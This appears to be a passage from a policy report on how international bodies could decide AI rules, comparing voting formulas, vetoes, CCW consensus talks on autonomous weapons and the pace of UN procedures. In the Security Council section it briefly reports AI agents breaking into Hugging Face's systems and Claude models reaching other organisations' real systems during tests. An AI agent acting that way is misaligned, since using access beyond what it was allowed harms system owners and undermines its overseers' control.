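O'Neill and Peleg recommend the same method for international organisations in general and call it voting "by count and account". They found it in a ruling from the 1630s by Menahem Mendel Krochmal, the rabbi of Kremsier in Moravia. Forty of the community's 45 members had backed one candidate for synagogue caretaker. The five opponents were a rich man, his sons and his sons-in-law, who together paid 60% of the dues. By local custom, a candidate needed the support of most members and also of members who together paid most of the dues. Krochmal upheld the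 custom, partly because he thought those who would pay more for the caretaker deserved more say. He then recalculated who would pay the caretaker's wages and found that the popular candidate's supporters would pay most of them.

The method's main attraction is that it is easy to negotiate. States can haggle for years over how many votes each should have, but there is little to bargain over when a proposal needs the support of more than half of the members and of members that contribute more than half of the money. The rule would also cause little deadlock, since it was only slightly harder to satisfy than an ordinary majority when O'Neill and Peleg tried it on the UN's voting records.

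### One decision under seven rules

Suppose the UN could bind its members and voted on a rule requiring developers to train their most powerful models to follow a short list of values. In one version, China, India and the United States vote no, because none of them wants other countries deciding what its companies build, and the other 190 states vote yes. In another, the 36 mostly rich countries that appear to have opposed Russia's draft on AI governance in November vote no, because they think the list is weak on human rights, and the other 157 vote yes. The percentages are the supporters' shares.

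| Rule | China, India and US against | 36 mostly rich countries against |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, two thirds needed | Passes (98%) | Passes (81%) |
| Votes by population, two thirds needed | Fails (61%) | Passes (87%) |
| Square-root votes, two thirds needed | Passes (about 88%) | Passes (about 82%) |
| Schwartzberg's formula, two thirds needed | Passes (72%) | Passes (69%) |
| EU double majority | Passes (98% of states, 61% of people, but only three opponents) | Passes (81% of states, 87% of people) |
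| Count and account, using UN dues | Passes (98% of states, 57% of dues) | Fails (81% of states, 38% of dues) |
| IMF votes, 85% needed | Fails | Fails |

The list of values passes in ten of the fourteen cases. Two of the four failures are at the IMF's threshold, where the United States can defeat the list alone in both versions, as it could under Forethought's two-thirds rule for a joint AGI project. Of the other two failures, one happens because the opponents have too many people and the other because they have too much money.

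The EU rule gives an odd result when the three giants vote against every other state. The others have less than 65% of the population, and win only because a blocking minority needs at least four states. If Tuvalu, with 9,800 people, joined the three, they could block the other 189 states. A UN version of the rule should require more than four states to block. Four is 15% of the EU's members, and 15% of the UN's would be 29.

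Under Schwartzberg's formula, support would fall just below two thirds if Brazil and South Korea joined the 36 opponents.

### Which rules states have accepted

One vote per state remains the normal rule. Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024) looked at treaties that states concluded or were negotiating that year and found that they typically gave each member one vote. The main exceptions let a regional body, such as the EU, vote on behalf of its members.

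Governments accept unequal votes mostly where an organisation lends money, runs a shared facility or manages trade in a commodity. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, an informal review, estimates that after the Second World War about 20% of organisations used weighted voting, 45% majority voting and 35% unanimity. Those with weighted voting include the World Bank, the development banks and ITER, an international fusion project in which the EU has 45% of the votes. Such bodies have a narrow job and an obvious measure of each member's share, such as capital paid in or sugar exported. No such measure exists for a country's share in deciding what an AI model should value.

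Poorer countries have resisted weighted votes elsewhere. In the 1970s, a dispute over votes delayed the founding of the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor areas. When the fund began, rich countries, oil exporters and other developing countries each held a third of the votes. Double majorities have met less resistance. If a decision comes to a vote at the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, it needs support from 60% of the members and from donors of 60% of the contributions.

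The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is perhaps the most encouraging case, because it governs what countries may produce as well as what they spend. According to O'Neill and Peleg, two thirds of the voting parties could change some of its targets if they also accounted for two thirds of consumption of the harmful chemicals. The parties later replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. Under both rules, changes also bound the states that had voted against them. But the parties had agreed to this in advance for a short list of chemicals, and each could measure what compliance would cost.

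No group of states has knowingly adopted Penrose's rule. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* lists the World Federalist Movement and the International Mycological Association among the bodies that use square-root votes. Poland argued for the rule at an EU summit in 2007 but, Machover writes, was left almost isolated. Yet Kurz and colleagues found that the EU Council's votes at the time already followed the square root of population closely, as a result of years of bargaining. Governments evidently objected less to the result than to the theory. Machover adds that they care far more about being able to block decisions than about helping to pass them, so they are likely to judge any formula by the coalitions it lets them block.

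The United States, which has the most important AI developers, would probably refuse a double-majority rule for AI, even though it is the fairest rule for counting states and people. The country has 4.2% of the world's people, so under the EU rule it could block a proposal only with allies that together had more than 30%. In the IMF, it has held a blocking share of the votes since it joined.

### Whether payment should buy a say over values

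In 1985 the US Congress passed the Kassebaum Amendment, which threatened to cut the American contribution by a fifth unless the UN made members' votes on budget matters proportional to their payments. The UN did not change its voting rules, but in 1986 members agreed to seek consensus on the size of the budget, which gave large contributors much of what they wanted.

Money already affects voting at the UN in another way. A state can lose its vote in the Assembly by falling two years behind on its contributions, and the payment of September 2026 ensured that the United States would keep its vote. The country still owed $4.26 billion at the end of that month, mostly for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). A US official had told Reuters that payments would depend on continued reform. A supporter of Schwartzberg's formula could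 say that it would at least make this influence public and would take votes away gradually as a state's debts grew, instead of all at once.

That is a reasonable argument about budgets. Krochmal's rich family would have paid most of the caretaker's wages, and governments that finance a fund to train AI engineers can fairly ask for more control over its spending.

The argument for weighting votes by financial contribution does not carry over to values. Members pay UN dues broadly according to their capacity to pay, as the General Assembly reaffirmed when it set the current scale, so the dues are much more like a tax than a purchase. They come to about $2 a year for each American and under three cents for each Indian. No democracy today gives a rich taxpayer extra votes on freedom of speech. China's share of the dues has grown about tenfold since 2004, so its voting weight would have grown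 as much, although nobody thinks its government's views on political petitions have become ten times more valuable. Rich democracies should be cautious about proposing a rule that would have helped them in 2004 but would help Beijing more whenever China's economy outgrew theirs.

Some of them might still want it. In the imagined vote, counting money lets the 36 countries defeat a list that is weak on human rights, but it would also let them defeat one that is strong on sharing AI's benefits with the poor. If the worry is that a majority might endorse abuses, it would be better to prevent any majority from overriding certain rights.

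### Publishing every count

The UN's staff could test these rules without amending the Charter or asking any government to give up a vote. Whenever the Assembly records a vote on AI, they could publish the supporters' share of the states, of the population and of the dues actually paid. Governments could then see who gained from each rule and on which subjects. The staff could also track whether governments carried out resolutions more often when they had passed by all three measures. If they did, that would support Schwartzberg's belief that large states ignore the Assembly because of how it votes.

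Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI may soon provide a better test of what states will accept. If it goes ahead, its founders will have to decide how its members vote. Allocating votes by contribution would follow the development banks. A rule that also counted members' populations would be new for a body of this kind, and would make it easier to propose a double majority of states and people for decisions about what AI should serve.

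## Vetoes and the consensus rule

A fairer way of counting votes makes no difference if one government can block what all the others support. This can happen in two of the bodies where states discuss AI. In the Security Council, each of the five permanent members has a veto. The talks on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention) work by consensus, so any of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can block a decision.

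Only permanent members of the Security Council have a veto, and they must use it by voting no on the record. Since 2022, the General Assembly has met within ten working days of a veto to debate it. Under consensus, Panama has the same formal right to object as Russia. But a government that depends on others for aid or protection will hesitate to object alone, while a powerful one can object to a single word in a closed meeting without casting a vote.

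### The arithmetic of a veto

The Council's fifteen members can vote yes or no in 32,768 different combinations. A resolution needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones, which happens in only 848 combinations, or 2.6%. In each of these, any permanent member could defeat the resolution by changing its vote, but any given elected member could do so in only 84. Rablen (2005), in *United Nations Security Council Reform*, found that each permanent member has 16.7% of the voting power and each elected member 1.65%. The ten elected members together therefore have slightly less than one permanent member. If the Council dropped the veto and still required nine votes, about 30% of the combinations would pass.

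These figures describe the rule better than they describe what the Council does. Rablen left out abstentions, and permanent members often abstain on a resolution they dislike instead of vetoing it. Diplomats also negotiate before they vote, so the Council still adopts dozens of resolutions in most years.

If 128 parties can each accept or reject a text, there are more than 10³⁸ possible combinations of responses. Under a strict consensus rule, the text passes in only one of them, when every party accepts it. Any party can therefore stop a text on its own, but has almost no power to get one adopted.

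### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's parties hold a Review Conference every five years. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing a majority from opening negotiations on binding rules at the 2021 conference. In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts the more cautious task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts agreed on those elements in September 2026.

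In October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a protocol, which is a treaty attached to the convention (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee responsible, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

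The Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026. Russia held it up on the first day by objecting to the agenda, in a dispute over the rights of observers that Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Most delegations supported Schialer's plan early in the week, but a majority was not enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text as it changed:

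| When | What the parties would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | "Negotiate" | A protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
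| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

Delegates agreed to the last version, which sets a target of 2028 but leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty or a list of suggestions. Any party can block either one.

Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so a Russian delegate would probably describe the events differently. Other reports agree on the outcome, but not on how bad it was. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls it a "significant achievement", while allowing that the glass might be half empty. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a press release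 in which the Swiss foreign ministry also welcomes the result. Nakamitsu and the ministry have a point, because the experts' old task was to list the elements of an instrument and the new one is to draft it. But the pro-treaty states gave up nearly everything that distinguished their proposal from another round of talks.

### How large the majority was

*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition campaigning for a treaty, gives a count from halfway through the conference. If all 98 belonged to the convention, they made up 77% of its 128 parties. The coalition counts 130 supporting countries worldwide, which must include some outside the convention.

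A stricter count gives a lower figure. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that by September 76 states had said they were ready to move to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties, which is 55% of all the parties. Between 55% and about three quarters of the states entitled to decide therefore supported a binding instrument. It would have won a simple majority on either count, but a two-thirds majority only on the higher one.

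The great powers were divided, and so were other states. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, lists China and Iran among the governments that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. Some of these governments may not have been speaking for their voters. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) cites a poll in which 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which helped to run the poll, campaigns for such a treaty, and respondents could support a treaty without wanting it next year. Even so, the poll's wording alone is unlikely to explain a figure that high.

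### What Russia and the United States said

Russia's head of delegation reportedly told the others that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. A delegate without instructions can abstain from a majority vote and let the rest go ahead, but has to object under consensus, so a foreign ministry can stop 127 other governments by not sending instructions. Some delegates suspected that the missing instructions were a tactic, and diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering.

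Russia has long argued that international humanitarian law, the rules on how to fight wars, already covers autonomous weapons. The argument is serious because the law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever weapon an army uses. Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross answered in NPR's report that the law depends on a commander who is accountable for each use of force, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable.

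The United States wanted voluntary guidelines instead of a treaty. According to the Guardian's sources, its delegates did look for a compromise. They mentioned that President Trump and President Xi had discussed human control of such weapons that same week, which suggests that the United States would rather settle the matter with China than with 127 other governments. Russia and the United States also have an interest in the outcome because both are developing these weapons.

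### Majorities in the General Assembly

On 29 October, three weeks before the Geneva conference, the same question went to a vote in New York in the General Assembly's First Committee, where every UN member can discuss disarmament. The committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The votes against came from Russia, the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, which together have less than 7% of the world's people.

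Opposition had grown slightly since December 2024, when 166 states voted for a resolution on the subject and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. That resolution led to two days of informal consultations in New York the following May, which 96 states attended, according to the coalition Stop Killer Robots. The coalition had earlier complained that some states worked to keep the resolution from starting negotiations in the Assembly itself (Stop Killer Robots, 2024).

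The majority could therefore pass any resolution it wanted in the Assembly, but in 2026 it voted to send the question back to the one forum where the objectors had a veto. It had another choice even within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that, under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties (65 or more) can have the UN Secretary-General convene a conference to negotiate a protocol. Seventy had already said they were ready to negotiate. Article 8 might not have helped them much, because it requires such a conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

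### The Security Council hears about frontier AI

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, held on 23 September 2026. The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel.

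By the time they spoke, Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions over five days by the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems in July, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. Bengio asked governments to license the most advanced AI and rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole. Altman told the Council that governments accountable to their people must shape the most important decisions, and that this would take international cooperation (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

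If France drafted a Security Council resolution requiring a licence to train any AI model above a certain size, the United States or China could veto it even if the other fourteen members voted yes. American companies would be the most affected, and the US delegate had just warned against global governance of AI. The UN Charter requires members to abstain from voting on their own disputes, but that rule does not apply to binding orders of this kind.

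The Council can, however, bind every other state. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. The five permanent members and any four elected ones could impose an AI licensing rule on Kenya in the same way, whether or not Kenya had a seat that year. The elected members can block a resolution if seven of them refuse to vote for it. But a Council rule on AI would contain only what the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France would all accept, and it would apply to 188 countries that have no veto.

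Rablen would abolish the veto and enlarge the Council to 25 members with weighted votes. He expected the permanent members to accept a plan if everyone else agreed on it. That seems optimistic, because each of them can also block the necessary change to the Charter.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments once considered abolishing the veto for one technology. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and license the rest. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The permanent members would keep their vetoes on other matters. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the few it had.

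Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy the bombs and then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto. At the end of December the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where abolishing the veto required the agreement of the Soviet Union, which had one. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

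The dispute over the veto was only one reason for the failure. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and halt its research while the United States still had the only bombs. Stalin had already ordered a bomb built and might have rejected any version of the plan. Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen an earlier draft without the punishment clause, thought the clause only made Soviet refusal almost certain. Whatever the voting rule, if a great power started to build bombs in secret, the others would have to decide whether to risk war.

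The plan also shows that a government's view of vetoes depends on whether it expects to win votes. The United States could offer to give up its veto in 1946 because it expected to win most votes at the UN, and it did not cast its first veto until 1970. The Soviet Union expected to lose and used its veto often. In October 2026 the United States was one of five states on the losing side, so it has much less reason to repeat Baruch's offer. China speaks warmly of the UN's role in AI, but it is unlikely to let a majority order inspections of its laboratories.

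### What a veto protects

Defenders of the veto argue that rules don't work when the leading powers reject them. The founders of the UN had watched the League of Nations fail. The United States never joined it, and Germany, Japan and Italy left in the 1930s. The founders preferred a Security Council that could not act against a great power to one that might start a world war by trying. For AI, the equivalent worry is that a licensing rule without the United States would leave out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and might hold back only developers who were already behind.

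Vetoes also protect minorities, including weak ones. In 2011 the United States, supported by Russia and China, wanted a CCW protocol that would have let armies keep many of their cluster bombs. More than a hundred states had already signed a treaty banning these weapons outright, and some of them feared that a weaker text would undermine it. Costa Rica spoke for about fifty objectors, and the protocol failed. Many of the pro-treaty states that the consensus rule frustrated in 2026 had benefited from it in 2011.

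The case for protecting minorities supports the Council's veto better than it supports consensus. A Council decision binds every state, so a government without a veto can be bound by a rule it never accepted, whereas a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. If 127 parties had adopted a protocol in November, Russia could have declined to join, and Christiano's and Besson's arguments for state consent require no more than that. Russia didn't need to object to avoid the protocol's obligations, and its objection stopped the others from using the CCW to accept them.

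A treaty may still affect a state that doesn't join, because members can refuse to trade in the banned weapon and public opinion may turn against anyone who uses it. That gives Russia a fair claim to argue about the wording, but it is a poor reason to let Russia decide whether there will be a treaty. A better rule would require delegates to seek consensus first and, if they fail, decide by a two-thirds majority, as the International Seabed Authority does on many questions. Any party to the CCW could block that change too.

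Besides the consensus rule, Human Rights Watch (2022) blames the CCW's lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines and threats to inclusivity. On the last day in November, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair because the conference had shut several non-member countries out of the negotiations. But the convention has produced law under the same rule, including a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. No major army depended on such lasers, so consensus was much easier to reach than it is on drones that armies already want.

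### Landmines and nuclear weapons

States that cannot get past a veto can make a treaty elsewhere. In 1996 the parties to the CCW agreed on rules for landmines that many governments considered far too weak. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, and they met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for a delay and an exception for Korea, got neither, and stayed out. Russia, China and India also stayed out, but 122 states signed the treaty in December.

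The Mine Ban Treaty worked better than a defender of vetoes would predict. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them nearly stopped. The United States never joined, but it hardly used antipersonnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty was weakest where its members faced an armed state that had not joined. Russia laid mines across Ukraine, the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and by early 2026 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left the treaty because they feared Russia.

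The nuclear ban has achieved much less. The General Assembly voted by majority in 2016 to open negotiations on it, and 122 states adopted the treaty the following year. More than 70 have joined, but none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has. No government has dismantled a warhead because of the treaty, though it may have added to the stigma against nuclear weapons, and some investors have sold their shares in companies that make them.

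The difference is probably due to who had the weapons and how much they needed them. Dozens of countries had landmines, so a treaty among willing states covered much of the problem, and the great powers could fight without them. Nuclear weapons belong to a few states that think their survival depends on them. Autonomous weapons fall in between. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some are easy to buy or even build, so a treaty without Russia and the United States could still restrain many armies and suppliers. But a small country facing a neighbour's drones would be under the same pressure that drove Finland out of the mine treaty.

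The most advanced AI models look more like nuclear weapons, since companies in two countries build nearly all of them. A treaty without those countries could not control what developers train their models to serve, but it could set conditions for selling the models in its member states. If 150 states agreed to admit only models that help with lawful petitions, American developers would have to choose between complying and losing customers. But a government whose economy already relied on American models might not dare to enforce the rule, and the governments that most dislike petitions would not sign.

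### Making objectors vote

Defenders of vetoes claim that rules need the leading powers' agreement. The majority at the CCW could test this by negotiating a treaty elsewhere if the instrument due in 2028 turns out to be voluntary. Researchers could then track what countries outside the treaty build, sell and use. The claim would look much weaker if those countries' exports of autonomous weapons fell within a few years, as the trade in landmines did, and stronger if treaty members started to leave as soon as a neighbour deployed the weapons.

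France or any other Council member could propose a narrow resolution on frontier AI. It might require only that a government warn another state within three days of learning that an AI agent from its territory has broken into that state's systems. The rule would place little burden on the United States and China and would protect both. A permanent member that vetoed it would have to explain itself in the General Assembly, and would find it hard to argue that it objected only to badly designed rules. If all five permanent members accepted it, Kenya would have a binding right to be warned, which neither the Geneva Dialogue nor any company has given it.

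## Whether slow procedures can keep pace with AI

Governments can be slow even when nobody blocks them. UN members agreed to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, but the Dialogue first met in July 2026, more than 21 months later. Its second meeting is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

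An interpreter who takes this long may be answering questions about systems that nobody uses any more, which matters more for some questions than for others.

### Six doublings before the first meeting

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier estimated a doubling time of around seven months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. The table applies both rates to the UN's timetable.

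| Step at the UN | Months after the Compact | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly agrees the terms, August 2025 | 11 | 3.1 doublings (8.5 times) | 1.6 doublings (3 times) |
| Assembly appoints the Panel, February 2026 | 17 | 4.6 doublings (25 times) | 2.4 doublings (5 times) |
| First Dialogue, July 2026 | 21.5 | 6 doublings (about 60 times) | 3.1 doublings (8 times) |
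| Second Dialogue, May 2027 | 31 | 8.7 doublings (about 420 times) | 4.5 doublings (22 times) |

Even if we count only from August 2025, when the Dialogue got its formal mandate, the faster rate gives nearly three doublings, or a sevenfold increase, before its first meeting.

The doubling time is fairly solid, but the horizons are less so. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

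The measure also leaves out tasks where success is hard to check, and models do worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon doesn't measure a model's values either. A model from September 2024 could already write a petition, and whether it agreed to depended on its training. Six doublings of the time horizon therefore matter a great deal for a rule about agents that break into other countries' computers, but hardly at all for a rule about petitions.

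### Where the months went

Governments spent 11 of the 21 months agreeing on the terms of the two bodies. Choosing the Panel's 40 members took more than five months, and the final preparations for Geneva took nearly five.

Consultation is slow mostly because it has to include many countries. The Dialogue's organisers consulted for months on several continents. A ministry with two officials for all digital policy can't answer a draft in a week, so if the UN hurried, governments with large staffs would have the most influence on the text. Governments could save time by holding fewer overlapping meetings. Brookings counts a G7 summit with AI executives, the UN Dialogue and two gatherings of the UN's telecommunication agency within roughly six weeks in the summer of 2026, while China was preparing its own conference.

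Translation also adds to the delay, but only a little. The UN has six official languages, and its staff need about a month to process a report of normal length. AI translates those six much better than it translates Tigrinya, so staff could probably save a few weeks by checking machine translations instead of translating from scratch.

Drafting by consensus took far more time. United Nations records show that in August 2025 the European Union's delegate welcomed the lack of objections and said the outcome "sends a strong signal to the world". But less than six months later, the United States voted against appointing the Panel's members. A vote in the spring of 2025 would probably have created much the same bodies sooner. However, the Group of 77 has a majority in the Assembly and could have passed a text that rich countries disliked, and those countries might then have stayed away from Geneva.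 Setting a deadline for consensus, and voting if there is still no agreement, would keep most of the pressure to compromise and remove most of the delay.

Neither AI body needed ratification, but a treaty would. Drafters choose how many states must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, and they can require too many. The treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it and some have not.

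The last cause is lack of will, which explains most of the thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons. Extra meeting days don't help when a delegation has no instructions to agree. But delegations do now pay attention to AI. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

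### Five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told its neighbours nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station found radioactive dust on their shoes. Five months later, on 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It needed the consent of only three states, got it the same day, and came into force thirty days later.

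Under the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a country must report any accident that could send a dangerous amount of radioactive material across a border. It has to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and the states that might be affected what happened, where and when. The OECD NEA lists 136 parties to the convention, four of them international organisations.

The negotiators had several advantages. Everyone had just seen the harm that staying silent about an accident could do. The agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before, so government experts could finish a draft in about four weeks. The great powers also had to give up nothing they wanted except the option of keeping quiet, because the duty to report did not require closing any reactors and left the reporting of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary.

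The convention was concluded quickly, but it is weak. In autumn 2017 monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and nobody could compel it to say more. The duty to report may not have applied, because the amounts that reached other countries were harmless. But the state where an accident happens is usually the first to judge whether the duty applies.

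The UN's Scientific Panel also worked quickly. It presented its preliminary report less than five months after the Assembly appointed it, and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)). This is weak evidence that governments could move as fast, because the panel's members did not have to consult governments or write rules, and describing a danger is much easier than agreeing on who must pay to reduce it.

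### The US-China arrangement on AI incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI. On Sunday 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not up for discussion. The two governments reached a deal by that Friday.

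*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' official texts, which are very short and almost identical. The two countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and agreed to establish a channel for reporting incidents. They didn't have to agree on a name for the technology, so the White House text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese text uses AI. China's commerce ministry said the first round had taken place within the two countries' existing trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)), which meant they didn't have to design a new forum.

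Bessent gave more detail in November, when he said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the leaders met in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That same week, American delegates in Geneva resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible, because a drone picking its own target does not clearly count as a major military action.

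The arrangement was quick partly because it left out the difficult parts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that no public statement explains who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had warned that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can test models, define thresholds and follow up. The 1986 convention, though a treaty, was nearly as quick, and it did specify what a report must contain.

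There is still a case for starting small. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted the talks to be a modest exchange about shared technical dangers, without export controls or a negotiated treaty. They also wanted technical experts to attend alongside senior officials, a lesson they drew from a stalled 2024 meeting in Geneva.

Like the nuclear convention, the arrangement followed an alarming event, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July. It also required little of either government. The talks on autonomous weapons are harder because no single disaster has forced every government to address the subject at once, and a treaty would take away weapons that armies are already buying. The consensus rule adds to the difficulty, but it can't be the only reason the talks are slow, because the nuclear agency's members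 also adopted their convention by consensus.

The United States and China gained speed by leaving every other state out. If an American AI agent got into a hospital's records in Nairobi, the published terms would not oblige the United States to tell Kenya. The 1986 convention avoided this problem by opening to every state the day it was adopted. The two governments could open their channel to other states in the same way once they have decided how it works.

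### Slow values and fast machines

Defenders of the UN's pace can reply that people's values change much more slowly than AI does. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights has protected free expression since 1948, and the doublings of METR's time horizon have not made that protection obsolete. A General Assembly text on petitions that took three years to negotiate would still apply to the models that existed by then. Technical limits become outdated much faster. A rule that covers models above a certain amount of training computation can miss dangerous ones within a few years, as developers learn to train more capable models with less computation.

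Haste can also produce mistakes that are hard to undo. Delegates in San Francisco finished the UN Charter in two months in 1945, after the great powers had settled the veto among themselves. The same five countries still have the veto, and each can block any amendment to the Charter. A charter of values for AI, written in a few weeks after a disaster, might be just as hard to correct.

The reply is right about principles such as free expression, but new abilities raise questions that nobody had to answer before, such as whether an AI agent may disobey its owner to protect a stranger. Companies also go on choosing alignment targets while governments deliberate at the UN, and users get used to the result. Between the Compact and the Geneva meeting, for example, Anthropic replaced the constitution it uses to train Claude.

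### Letting a technical body change the numbers

Governments have often dealt with slow procedures by fixing principles in a treaty or law and letting a smaller body update the details. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can change that figure as technology develops. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

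Shipping offers a worldwide example. Under the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, an amendment needed the active acceptance of two thirds of the parties, and none of the amendments that governments adopted ever took effect. The 1974 version treats governments that do nothing as agreeing, so a technical amendment comes into force on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. States still consent, because they accepted this procedure when they joined.

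An AI treaty could work in much the same way. Its text might require states to warn each other when an AI agent enters foreign systems, and require developers to be able to shut their models down. A technical body would define a reportable incident, choose the tests and revise the computing threshold, perhaps twice a year. Drafters should be careful about copying the tonnage rule, however, because if states with half of the world's AI computing power could reject a change, the United States could probably do so alone. The Scientific Panel could not serve as the technical body under its current mandate, which forbids it to prescribe anything.

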